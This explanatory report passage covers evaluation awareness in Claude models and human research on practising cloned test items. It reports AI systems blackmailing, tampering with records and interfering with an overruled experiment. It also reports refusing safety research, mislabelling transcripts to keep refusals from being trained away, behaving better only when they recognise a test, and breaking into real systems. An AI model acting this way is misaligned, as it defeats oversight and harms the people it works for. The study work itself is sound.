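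This second result is an example of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 showed it more often than earlier models in every evaluation that checked for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version in situations where it was about to be replaced. The model remarked on being evaluated in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that the model referred unambiguously to being evaluated in 58% of its cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

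The institute also asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to distinguish evaluations from real use, and the model did no better than its predecessors. It was apparently not much better at detecting tests, but it more readily generated the idea that it might be in one. Anthropic interprets the evidence the same way.

Anthropic says it does not fully understand why the model developed a habit of describing its situation as a test, but it expects a link with its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. The habit also appeared during that training, mostly in exercises about high-stakes conduct. In one exercise, the model described its situation as a test of whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve its existence. A model could naturally learn to do this from thousands of stories in which an AI about to be replaced has a chance to cheat.

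Other evidence suggests that lookalikes are at most part of the cause. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes evaluation awareness as the likely default for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, another FAR.AI talk, reports results for deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The method cut the rate of scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about 30-fold, but the models also became more aware of their situation during the training.

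The Haiku 4.5 disclosure is the clearest case of a developer declining to rely on a suite of clones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model covers a suite with three families of scenarios, meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and the framing of someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because Haiku 4.5 often said in all three that it might be in a test. It also expected that the model recognised the tests in many runs where it did not say so, since the suite contained only "many similar variants of three core scenarios". (Three families also make for a small sample statistically, however many variants each one has.)

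Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly on the suite. In the handful of bad runs, it may have misunderstood the scenario. Anthropic still thought the suite was worth running because a poor result would have been worrying. A honeypot suite can therefore still help reveal problems after a good score has stopped being reassuring.

### Three explanations of a low score

Suppose a model rarely misbehaves in honeypots after safety training. The training may have taught it to avoid the particular misdeeds it practised on, such as blackmail or tampering with a rival, and little else. It may have taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them. Or it may have improved the disposition the test is meant to measure.

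These explanations predict different rates of misbehaviour in other scenarios:

| Explanation | New lookalikes | A different scenario that is plainly a test | A different scenario that the model takes for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix | Low | High | High |
| Recognition of tests | Low | Low | High |
| General improvement | Low | Low | Low |

As before, new lookalikes cannot separate the explanations. The last column is the most informative but the hardest to fill, because researchers cannot easily build a scenario that a capable model believes is real. It is not enough to look only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points out that if a model voices suspicion in 20% of runs, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80%. OpenAI similarly warns that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about oversight outside a scenario's story,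 may not stay legible in a model's written reasoning.

A model could also learn to recognise only the trained kind of scenario as a test. Its results in the table would look the same as those of a narrow fix. Researchers can tell the two apart by stopping the model from recognising the lookalikes as tests and checking whether it still behaves well in them. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5.

### Suppressing the recognition

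A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable ideas. Anthropic compared early and late versions of Sonnet 4.5 and looked for directions that had become more active on honeypots. Several related to fakery, including one for fabricated or suspicious content, one for fiction, and one for text that seems machine-generated. The researchers suppressed 14 such directions, one at a time, while the model took the tests.

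| Test | Sonnet 4 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | about 11% | 0% | over 80% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | over 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | – | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. In one scenario, the AI had been sharing its company's techniques with students against the rules and could delete the files before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses and reports what it has done. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal response to this prompt does not mention a test,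 so recognizing the test seems to have influenced its behavior without appearing in the response.

The researchers also suppressed ten random directions, and the model never misbehaved, so the misbehaviour is less likely to have come from the damage that any such interference does. They could not rule out that the directions they had found mix the idea of a test with ideas about ethics, although nothing in how they found them suggested this.

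Recognition could explain most of the improvement on the synthetic honeypots, because the worst result, 8–9%, is close to Sonnet 4's 11%, and 100 prompts are too few to tell the two apart. But this is the worst of 14 results, and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. Recognition explains little of the improvement on research sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time, but with this recognition suppressed, it misbehaved in at most a few percent of runs, far below Sonnet 4's 40%. On financial crimes, suppression made no difference.

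The effect was largest on the prompts that most resembled the training data. One would expect this if training on prompts similar to the test had taught the model to recognise such prompts, but with only three sets of prompts it could easily be a coincidence.

Sabotage of a rival was among the things Sonnet 4.5 had practised resisting, so its resilience on research sabotage could come from either a narrow fix or a general improvement. In the broader audits, which help more to tell these apart, Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on overall misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the test-related directions in a smaller set of 50 audits, Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. But it never did worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, which suggests that some of its improvement is general.

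Pan argues on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for safety research, that awareness of tests seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 appear better behaved than it is. Anthropic similarly attributes part of the model's improvement to evaluation awareness, and part to other causes. It suspects that the mechanism is fairly innocent and that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its principles. Even if that is right, the reminder may be missing in real use, in which case the tests will underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

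In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do safety research, citing concerns about its direction or about their own involvement in training. A test that counts only sabotage would score such a refusal as a pass.

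### New settings in 2026

If a low honeypot score reflected a general improvement, models with low scores should also behave well in unfamiliar situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulated settings. Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Haiku 4.5 is among the models they list, so their results are not direct evidence about lookalike training. They do list Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on the original honeypots.

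In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the humans have overruled it. Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to tidy up records that reveal a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. Opus 4.5 tampered with the records in 2 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 in 8 of 20. In a third, a fictional Anthropic is about to publish a misleading safety result. In one transcript of this scenario, Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped word a post that raised the matter with outsiders.

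Ranking models by these numbers would be a mistake. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures and refined them against particular models, including Opus 4.5, so a model may look better only because nobody tuned a scenario to it. Twenty runs per model also leave a wide margin of error.

The settings also measure different behaviours. In the blackmail scenario, a model harms someone to protect its position or its goal. In the AI company scenario, it overrides people because it thinks they are doing wrong, and in the fraud scenario, it obeys someone it should refuse. A model could improve on the first behaviour but not the others without any contamination. The new settings show that a score of 0% on the old honeypots is weak evidence about agentic misbehaviour in general, but they don't show that the old score was wrong.

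In their best-controlled experiment, which compares each model with itself, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, either to distress AI test subjects or to help with surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when the prompt said that transcripts with the correct label would be used to train the refusals away, but in only 3.3% when it said this about the opposite label. Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have influenced the label. A stricter definition of compliance removed most of the problem, and Opus 4.8 then labelled 92.2% of the transcripts correctly even when the prompt said that the correct label would lead to the refusals being trained away.

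In a new result from the same article, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

Real incidents have since exposed failures that the broader tests also missed. In an assessment published later in 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

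Before release, Anthropic's behavioural tests led it to judge Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then built new tests modelled on the incidents. In 150 runs of one of them, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 82% of the time, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The pre-release tests did not include a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The decisive comparison between training on test lookalikes and training on advice also relied on a similar automated assessment, so its reliability depends on which situations that assessment covered.

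These tests also suggest that a model that thinks it is being tested can behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks the tester wants. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. A model that sees through a honeypot has a reason to avoid the bad action, because that is obviously what the tester is looking for. But breaking in is the assignment in a hacking exercise, so a model that believes the target is fake has a reason to go ahead.

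### Is it wrong to train on a known failure?

A developer who has seen a model blackmail someone might reasonably object that safety work consists of training on known failures. Engineers repair the faults they find, and nobody would ask them to leave a fault in place to keep its test informative. On this view, training on the lookalike scenarios was a sensible repair, and "contamination" is the wrong word for it.

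Kutasov and colleagues accept the argument for narrow faults. If a model is vulnerable to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards), they think it makes sense to train on that jailbreak directly. The test and the problem are then nearly the same, so a good score means the problem is gone.

They consider blackmail a different case because it came from a wider gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but the honeypots showed what could go wrong when the model acted on its own. Blackmail was only the example that someone had thought to test. Training on it would probably fix that example without closing the wider gap. They write that it would also "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

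Developers cannot always tell in advance whether a fault is narrow. They can find out by training on it and then checking other scenarios, but only if they have held some back.

The boundary between practising for the test and teaching the underlying principle is also less sharp than the comparison of lookalikes and advice suggests, because all deliberate safety training is designed to some degree with the failure in mind. Kutasov and colleagues started their advice data from a short summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Many of the resulting questions involve a user who could reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight. The moral problem is therefore much the same as in the honeypots, although the situation, the format and the person facing the choice are different.

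The objection and the reply are compatible in practice. A developer can train on a known failure and keep the old test to detect whether the failure returns, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. But the developer can no longer cite a good score on that test as evidence about the wider class of behaviour, because that claim needs a test that the training did not resemble.

Anthropic now faces this choice again, because it has made the scenarios modelled on the 2026 incidents a standard part of its pre-release testing while expanding its alignment training. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs of the hacking test, far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It measured this in an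 evaluation held out of training, which makes the result more persuasive than a lower score on a practised scenario. The incident scenarios will stay equally informative only if lookalikes are kept out of the training data, for example by using separate generators for the exercises and the tests.

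## What do people gain from practising on cloned test items?

People who practise on cloned test items usually score a little higher on new clones, but rarely on other kinds of test. Average gains mostly fall between a fifth and two fifths of a standard deviation, or three to six points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ability tests and small amounts of practice, which limits what we can infer about a language model trained on thousands of clones.

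### One clone of each question

Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, tested the effect directly. ETS, which produces the GRE, wanted to know whether it could keep using a template after students had seen one of its items. It worried that students might memorise a rule that works for only one family, such as adding the two numbers whenever a question mentions jelly beans. The GRE map question has such a rule, since the first quantity is always greater.

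The researchers gave 406 undergraduates two mathematics tests of 27 questions each. Everyone took the same second test, which used retired GRE questions. The first test came in six versions, and each of its questions corresponded to one in the second test. Some were clones, with the same mathematics but new names, numbers and settings. Others were "matched" questions, which were different GRE questions of similar difficulty on the same area of mathematics. The rest were "appearance variants", or decoys, which looked like the original but changed the mathematics. For example, the decoy for a word problem about Mary and her bike was also about Mary and her bike, but required a different calculation.

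The 27 questions formed three sets of nine. The table shows the average number correct in each set on the second test, adjusted for the students' ability.

| Question seen in the first test | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| Matched question | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Clone | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |

In sets B and C, students who had seen clones scored almost half a question higher than students who had seen matched questions, a gain of about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations. In set A they did slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The average gain over all 27 questions was therefore under 3 percentage points.

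On average, decoys lowered students' scores by more than twice as much as clones raised them. Students who had seen a decoy scored 4 to 8 points lower than students who had seen a matched question, although in set C the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Many students apparently reused a method because the new question looked like the old one, without checking that the method still applied.

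The type of question seen earlier accounted for 3%, 7% and 4% of the variation in scores on the three sets, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. These figures include the harm done by decoys, so they overstate the effect of clones alone. Ability, as measured by the first test, accounted for 43% to 46%.

Morley and colleagues also conclude that decoys interfere with transfer between clones, and that mixing decoys into a test could stop students from using shortcuts. The published averages do not establish this, because they pool students who saw clones alongside decoys with students who saw clones without decoys. A later summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (edited by Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) adds that students whose first test included decoys had lower average scores. But decoys lowered scores on the questions they resembled, which made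 up a third of the second test, so the average would have fallen even if the clones had helped just as much.

Before the second test, half of the students saw explanations of the questions they had got wrong, but this made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have been too brief, or the mathematics too unfamiliar. Olmo 3 gained a great deal from worked solutions to murder mysteries, but it trained on hundreds of them, whereas the students read each explanation once and went straight on to the next test.

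The experiment probably underestimates what practice can do. Each student saw at most one clone of any question, and only nine clones in all. The comparison group also practised, on matched questions, so the result measures only what clones add to ordinary practice. But the second test followed within minutes, and the instructions warned students that some problems might resemble earlier ones, which may have led them to look for clones.

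### Identical forms, alternate forms and clones

Most research on practice looks at people who take a whole test twice. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the review from Graz, draws on several meta-analyses in which people gain an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when they retake the identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate form, a different set of items meant to measure the same thing. These gains would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile with an identical test and the 59th with an alternate form.

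Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants and found that scores rose with repeated testing but did not improve further after the third sitting. Gains are larger when the second test follows soon after the first, but they remain noticeable after several years. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, point out that research on ageing often ignores practice effects because researchers assume they are small or brief, although they can reach 0.40 standard deviations or more. A gain that large could hide a real decline when researchers use repeated tests to track change.

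Retesting people with an alternate form instead of the same test roughly halves the gain from practice, but the reduction seems to depend on how different the new items are. According to the Graz review, when an alternate form differs from the original only in surface features, gains are often almost as large as with an identical form. A form made of clones would then limit practice effects hardly more than reusing the original test.

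This is the most important finding in the human research for anyone who plans to refresh a benchmark from its own templates, but it rests on few studies. The review cites four: two by Arendasy and Sommer (2013 and 2017), one by Matton and colleagues, and the GRE experiment. The GRE experiment cannot really support the comparison, because none of its students saw the same question twice.

Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, ran the largest of the experiments described here that compare types of form. They randomly assigned 960 people to five conditions and gave them four ability tests twice, about a month apart. The conditions varied the form used for the retest and how the computer chose the questions. Some used a fixed list of items, while others used an adaptive test, in which the computer picked each item based on the person's performance so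 far. An adaptive first test substantially reduced the gain on the second. Apparently, people learned while taking the fixed test and had less chance to do so on the adaptive one.

In *How to get really smart* (Freund and Holling, 2011), 189 participants took two tests made up of figural matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker must work out what belongs in the empty cell of a grid of shapes. A computer program generated the items using strict construction rules. The second test was either identical to the first or a parallel form, and some participants received training in between. Training raised scores beyond the effect of retesting, but there was no large difference between the identical and parallel forms.

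That fits the claim about clones, but a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference. If half the participants took each form, and their first and second scores had a correlation of about 0.75, the difference between the two average gains would have a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations. The gap between identical and alternate forms in the meta-analyses is only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so a gap of that size might not have shown up clearly. Freund and Holling also found that individuals varied greatly in how much they gained, so the average gain is a poor guide to any one person's gain.

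A small experiment in medical education suggests otherwise. In *The test developer's dilemma* (2023), 46 learners on five training programmes took two 60-item tests. The second test contained each item from the first as an exact copy, a clone or a complete rewrite. The researchers counted how often a learner got an item right the first time and wrong the second, which suggests that the first answer was a guess. This happened for 15% of the rewritten items but only 5% of the exact copies, presumably because learners remembered their earlier answers. Clones also reduced the effect of memory, and the researchers consider them a promising substitute for expensive rewriting.

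The sample is tiny, and the measure captures only one way practice can help. If a changed detail makes the answer "D" instead of "C", a learner who remembers "C" gains nothing, but one who remembers how to solve that kind of problem still gains. Clones can therefore protect a test against recall while leaving it open to practice on the method. Similarly, when Olmo 3 was trained on exact copies, it mostly memorised the Python exercises but learned something that applied to all the murder mysteries.

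### Items built from rules

If people mostly carry over a method, practice should help most on items that share a method. *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* (Wing, 1980) supports this with an analysis of the scores of 66,303 applicants for US federal government jobs. Each applicant took five scored sections and an unscored sixth, which was a second version of one of the five. Wing compared groups who had taken the same two versions in opposite orders, which separated the effect of practice from any difference in difficulty between the versions.

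Practice helped most on the induction and deduction sections, which included letter series, geometric analogies and tables with missing values. It helped less with arithmetic, and least with vocabulary, reading and general knowledge. Wing concludes that practice works best on item types built from specific rules. Even on the induction and deduction sections, the gains were small, typically a point or two out of 30 items, and practice accounted for no more than 2.5% of the variation in scores on any section. But the applicants had practised for only 35 minutes, during the same exam, on items that were not clones.

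Figural matrices are a clear example of a test built from rules, because researchers can write the rules down and teach them. *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests* (Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) used four rules. Under "addition", the symbols in the first two cells of a row combine to give the third. "Subtraction" removes symbols instead. Under "intersection", the third cell keeps only the symbols that the first two share, and under "single element addition" it keeps only those that appear in just one of them. Previous research had found the last two rules harder.

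In these puzzles the rules are radicals and the symbols are incidentals. Someone who already knows the rules therefore has a large part of the template, and only needs to recognise which rules apply and carry them out. They don't have to discover the rules, which is most of what the test is supposed to measure.

Earlier experiments had found that people scored higher when they were taught all the rules than when they were taught none. Krautter and colleagues randomly assigned 287 people to four groups. One group was taught no rules, and the others were given a brief explanation of the two easy rules, the two hard rules or all four. Everyone then solved 26 matrices by choosing symbols from a set of 20, so nobody could work backwards from a short list of possible answers.

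| Rules taught | People | Median share of rules solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 88% |
| Easy rules | 68 | 88% |
| Hard rules | 78 | 95% |
| All four rules | 67 | 92% |

Teaching the hard rules worked best. A randomly chosen person from this group was more likely to score higher than a randomly chosen person from the untaught group than to score lower, by 39 percentage points. People taught the hard rules also did better on the easy ones, while teaching the easy rules made no measurable difference to performance on either.

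Surprisingly, the group taught all four rules did worse than the group taught two of them. Krautter and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention to the hard rules when they had more to read. The groups may also have differed by chance from the start, since no earlier test checked that they were equal. Most participants were well educated and solved nearly everything, which left little room for improvement. The group taught all four rules did better than the untaught group, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so the experiment is better evidence that teaching rules can help than of which rules to teach.

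Commercial test preparation combines such teaching with practice. The Graz review distinguishes three levels of preparation. Familiarising people with the mechanics of a test reduces their anxiety but barely affects their scores. Practice on sample items raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and by more when the samples closely resemble the real items. Coaching, which adds formal instruction, feedback and advice on strategy, raises scores by 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations, but only slightly if it doesn't include practice.

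Preparation also raises a fairness problem, because some people have better access to it than others. Universities and companies have responded by offering everyone cheap or free practice materials, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose a similar approach for language models.

### Learning which strategy works

The leading explanation for these gains is the strategy-refinement hypothesis. People can solve the same kind of item in several ways, some faster or more reliable than others. With a matrix puzzle, for example, one person works out what belongs in the empty cell and then looks for it among the options, while another tries each option in turn and eliminates those that don't fit. According to the hypothesis, people remember roughly how well each approach has worked on items with particular features, and with practice they choose better approaches.

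Updating this memory takes mental effort, and a person struggling with an item has none to spare. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people refine their strategies mainly on items they find fairly easy, such as those they have at least a 70% chance of answering correctly. In the two-parameter model with a = 1, these are items whose difficulty is at least 0.85 below the person's θ.

This explains several otherwise unconnected results. An identical test shares more features with the original than an ordinary alternate form does, so more of what people have learned about strategies applies to it. People refine their strategies gradually, so scores keep rising for more than one retest. Adaptive tests reduce the gain because they usually select items that the test-taker has a 50% chance of solving, which leaves little capacity for learning. More direct evidence comes from an eye-tracking experiment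 that the Graz review credits to Loesche and colleagues. People switched to more effective and efficient strategies after a tutorial on how to solve the items.

The hypothesis also implies that more able people should gain more from a fixed test, because they find more of its items easy. The evidence on this conflicts. An early meta-analysis by Kulik and colleagues found larger gains for people of high general ability, but in the GRE experiment the benefit of a clone did not depend on ability.

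The newest study did not find a link with ability either. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times. Overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points (two thirds of a standard deviation) at each retest, much more than usual. The rate of improvement did not differ significantly between people, so it could not be related to their initial ability, but a sample of 203 might be too small to detect modest differences.

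Pallentin and colleagues also measured four kinds of mental operation separately. Memory improved the most and creativity the least. The small gain in creativity is consistent with practice helping mainly where there is a reliable method to learn. The gain in memory is harder to interpret, because people may have found better ways of memorising or may have remembered some of the material. Strategy refinement is therefore unlikely to explain all the gains. The results also show that an average over many kinds of test can hide large differences between them.

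### A narrow skill or a general ability?

Psychologists usually picture mental abilities as a hierarchy, with narrow skills (such as solving matrix puzzles or completing number series) at the bottom, broader abilities above them, and general ability at the top. In this picture, general ability explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Practice could produce a gain at any level. If it raised general ability, scores should also rise on tests that the person had not practised.

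Gains from retesting or preparation generally do not extend to higher-order traits. The Graz review lists more than ten studies, by several research groups, that found this. Such studies typically also find that practice leaves the statistical properties of the items intact, although Freund and Holling found that the relative difficulty of their items had changed. On this evidence, someone who practises matrix puzzles gets better at matrix puzzles but not at reasoning in general.

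Whether such a gain makes the score misleading depends on what the test is meant to measure. The higher score accurately reflects how well someone solves matrix puzzles. But employers and universities use these puzzles because scores on them normally indicate general ability, which the score overstates after practice. Shallow generalization raises the same problem in language models. A model may get better at MuSR mysteries without a matching improvement in reasoning, which the mysteries are meant to measure.

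A rise in the overall score does not show whether practice improved one general ability or several separate skills. In Pallentin and colleagues' study, the overall score combined results from all four operations, and people had practised every one of them, so it would have risen by the same amount in either case. Averaging over a suite of benchmarks has the same weakness if a model has trained on material similar to each of them.

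The studies on the list do not carry equal weight. The review counts Krautter and colleagues among those that found no general improvement, but their participants took only the matrices test, so the experiment could not have detected one. A failure to find transfer is also weaker evidence than a positive result, particularly when the practice was short. An hour of puzzles is unlikely to change an adult's general ability, so finding no change after an hour says little about what a thousand hours would do.

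### From people to language models

The most obvious difference between people and models is the amount of practice. A student in the GRE experiment saw nine clones, once each, while language models train on hundreds or thousands, sometimes many times each. People also stop improving after about three sittings, while both Qwen models continued to improve after five passes through the MuSR duplicates. Human effect sizes therefore can't tell us how much a model's score will rise.

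People can improve by taking a test, even without feedback, but a model ordinarily does not, because its weights stay fixed while it answers a benchmark. Models practise during training, so human practice and coaching are a closer comparison than human retesting. The adaptive tests that reduce learning in people would not prevent it in a model that has already trained on clones.

The finding that people's gains remain narrow justifies suspicion when a model's gain has appeared on only one family of items, but it can't show that the model's gain is narrow. An adult's general ability is hard to change by any means, so when a person's score jumps after a week of practice, a narrow skill is by far the most likely explanation. A model's general ability is not so stable during training, and the same process that teaches it a template can also improve its broader abilities, as probably happened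 when Olmo 3 trained on the MBPP duplicates.

The idea that a test is vulnerable when one method or answer works for the whole family of items does carry over. This vulnerability depends much more on how the items are built than on who takes them. Changing names and settings protects against a test-taker who has memorised particular answers, but not against one who has learned the rule. Many safety tests are extreme cases, because the rule can be as simple as leaving the secret payments alone. However, none of the human experiments described here tested dispositions.

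Decoys like the GRE ones could test whether a model has learned such a rule. A decoy for the email test would keep the assistant, the manager and the payments, but have an authorised auditor ask the assistant for the payment records. The assistant should then hand them over. A model that had learned in training to leave the payments alone in any such story would do worse on the decoy than it did before that training, as the students did when a familiar-looking question required different mathematics.

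## How much evidence do many variants of one scenario give?

Many variants of one scenario usually give much less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. In the example worked out below, 300 clones of three scenarios give about as much evidence of how a model behaves in general as ten unrelated items. The statistics come from psychometricians, who first modelled item families to cut the cost of exam questions.

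### A distribution for each family

Before a new exam question counts towards anyone's score, the exam board normally gives it to a few hundred people and estimates its difficulty and discrimination from their answers. Psychometricians call this calibrating the item. A template can produce thousands of questions, but calibrating each one separately would use up much of the effort the template saves. Glas and van der Linden proposed calibrating the whole family of questions from a template instead.

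Their model has two levels. On the first, every clone has its own response curve, of the kind already used for the murder mysteries:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On the second level, the clone's discrimination a, difficulty b and guessing floor c are random draws from a distribution that belongs to its family. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, write it as

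(a, b, logit c) ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

Each family has its own μ, which contains the averages, and its own Σ, which describes how widely the clones spread around them and whether harder clones also tend to discriminate better. The model uses the logit of c, the logarithm of c/(1 − c), because a normal distribution requires a quantity that can take any value, and c must stay between 0 and 1. If only the difficulty varies, the second level sets a clone's b equal to the family average plus a random deviation.

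To calibrate a family, the exam board tries out a sample of its clones and estimates μ and Σ from the answers. If those estimates are precise enough, a new clone needs no trial, because the board already knows the distribution its parameters come from. An adaptive test can then pick the family that suits its current estimate of the test-taker's θ and draw a clone from that family at random. Glas and van der Linden tested the calibration and the selection in simulations based on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and report that both were accurate.

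Geerlings and colleagues extended the model to explain why one family is harder than another. They treat a family's average difficulty as a sum of the effects of its radicals:

average b = d₁β₁ + d₂β₂ + …

where β is the effect of a radical and d is the number of times the template uses it. They applied this to picture analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?") from an intelligence test that 1,350 children had taken. Two of the proposed radicals were the number of changes that turn picture A into picture B, such as a rotation, and the number of shapes in picture A. In this model the radicals set the centre of the family, and the incidentals only spread the clones around it. Estimating that spread takes a fair number of clones. The test had three items in each of its 11 families, so Geerlings and colleagues assumed that all the families had the same Σ.

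In the email test, the secret payments and the coming replacement would help set the average, and names such as Iris and Otto would contribute to the spread. The assistant's motive was nearly incidental for Claude Opus 4 but a radical for GPT-4.1, so the two motives would need separate families for GPT-4.1.

### Why the family's curve is flatter

An exam board that relies on family calibration does not know the exact difficulty of the clone a student gets. Its best prediction is the average success rate over the family, which differs from the success rate on a clone of average difficulty.

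Suppose a = 1, there is no guessing, and a student has θ = 1. The student has a 73% chance of success on a single item with b = 0. Now suppose half the family's clones have b = −1 and half have b = 1. The student succeeds on 88% of the easy clones and 50% of the hard ones, an average of 69%. The easy clones are only 15 points above the single item's 73% because the curve levels off towards 1, while the hard ones are 23 points below it. If the difficulties instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average is about 70%.

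For a student with θ = −1, the effect reverses, and the average rises from 0.27 to about 0.30. Averaging therefore pulls predictions towards 50% from both sides, which flattens the curve. Near its middle, the curve for this family resembles that of a single item with a discrimination of about 0.83 instead of 1. For a student of middling ability, the information from an answer is proportional to the square of the discrimination, so each answer provides about 30% less. The exam would need around 45% more questions to make up the difference.

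Fitting one curve to all the clones and ignoring the spread can make the template's items seem to discriminate poorly even if each clone discriminates well. In simulations for *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2016), unmodelled differences in difficulty biased estimates of other item parameters in predictable ways but had little effect on estimates of people's ability.

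Bejar and colleagues found something similar when they simulated an adaptive GRE test. They compared an ideal case, where all clones of a template had identical parameters, with three cases where the clones' difficulties had standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58. The variation did not raise or lower scores on average. The smallest spread reduced precision by almost nothing, while the two larger ones reduced it noticeably and by roughly equal amounts. Bejar and colleagues regard this as good news because a slightly longer test can restore precision, but bias would be harder to remove.

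Bejar and colleagues took these spreads from repeated calibrations of identical questions, not from real clones. The estimated parameters of an identical question differ a little with each calibration. The simulation therefore shows how a given spread would affect a score, but not how much real clones differ.

### How alike are real clones?

Bejar and colleagues also tested 243 real students who had already taken the GRE. They turned 147 questions from a GRE practice pool into templates and built an adaptive test of 28 questions, 14 to 21 of them clones generated during the test. The students' scores on this test and the real GRE correlated at 0.87, as high as the correlation between two sittings of the GRE itself. Their average score was 25 points lower than on the real exam, which the researchers attributed to weaker motivation and to the tendency of unusually high scores to fall on a second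 test.

A good correlation for the whole test could hide large differences between clones, so the researchers also compared the clones directly. Each of three fixed forms contained one clone from each of 20 further templates, and each student took one form. The difficulties of the 20 questions correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between forms, so a template that produced a hard question on one form usually did so on the others. Average answering times were also similar for clones of the same template but differed widely between templates. Only about 90 students took each form, so some of the remaining disagreement must be chance error in the estimates.

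However, test developers had screened these templates by writing out sample clones by hand and rejecting any template whose clones seemed to vary more than minimally in difficulty. The results show that experts can produce families of items that are nearly equal in difficulty, but not that every template will produce one.

Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan (2002), in *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning Within Antonym and Analogy Variant Families*, similarly found that variants of the same verbal question had very similar difficulties in the live GRE. In a simulation, scoring students with only family-level information reduced precision by less than 10% compared with using every item's true parameters.

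In *Items by Design*, Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) built two families of GRE word problems by varying features systematically, rather than trying to hold difficulty constant, to find out how the features affected the items' statistics. In the terms of Geerlings and colleagues, this amounts to estimating the β values. A test developer who knows those effects could use them alongside trial data and recruit fewer students for the trial.

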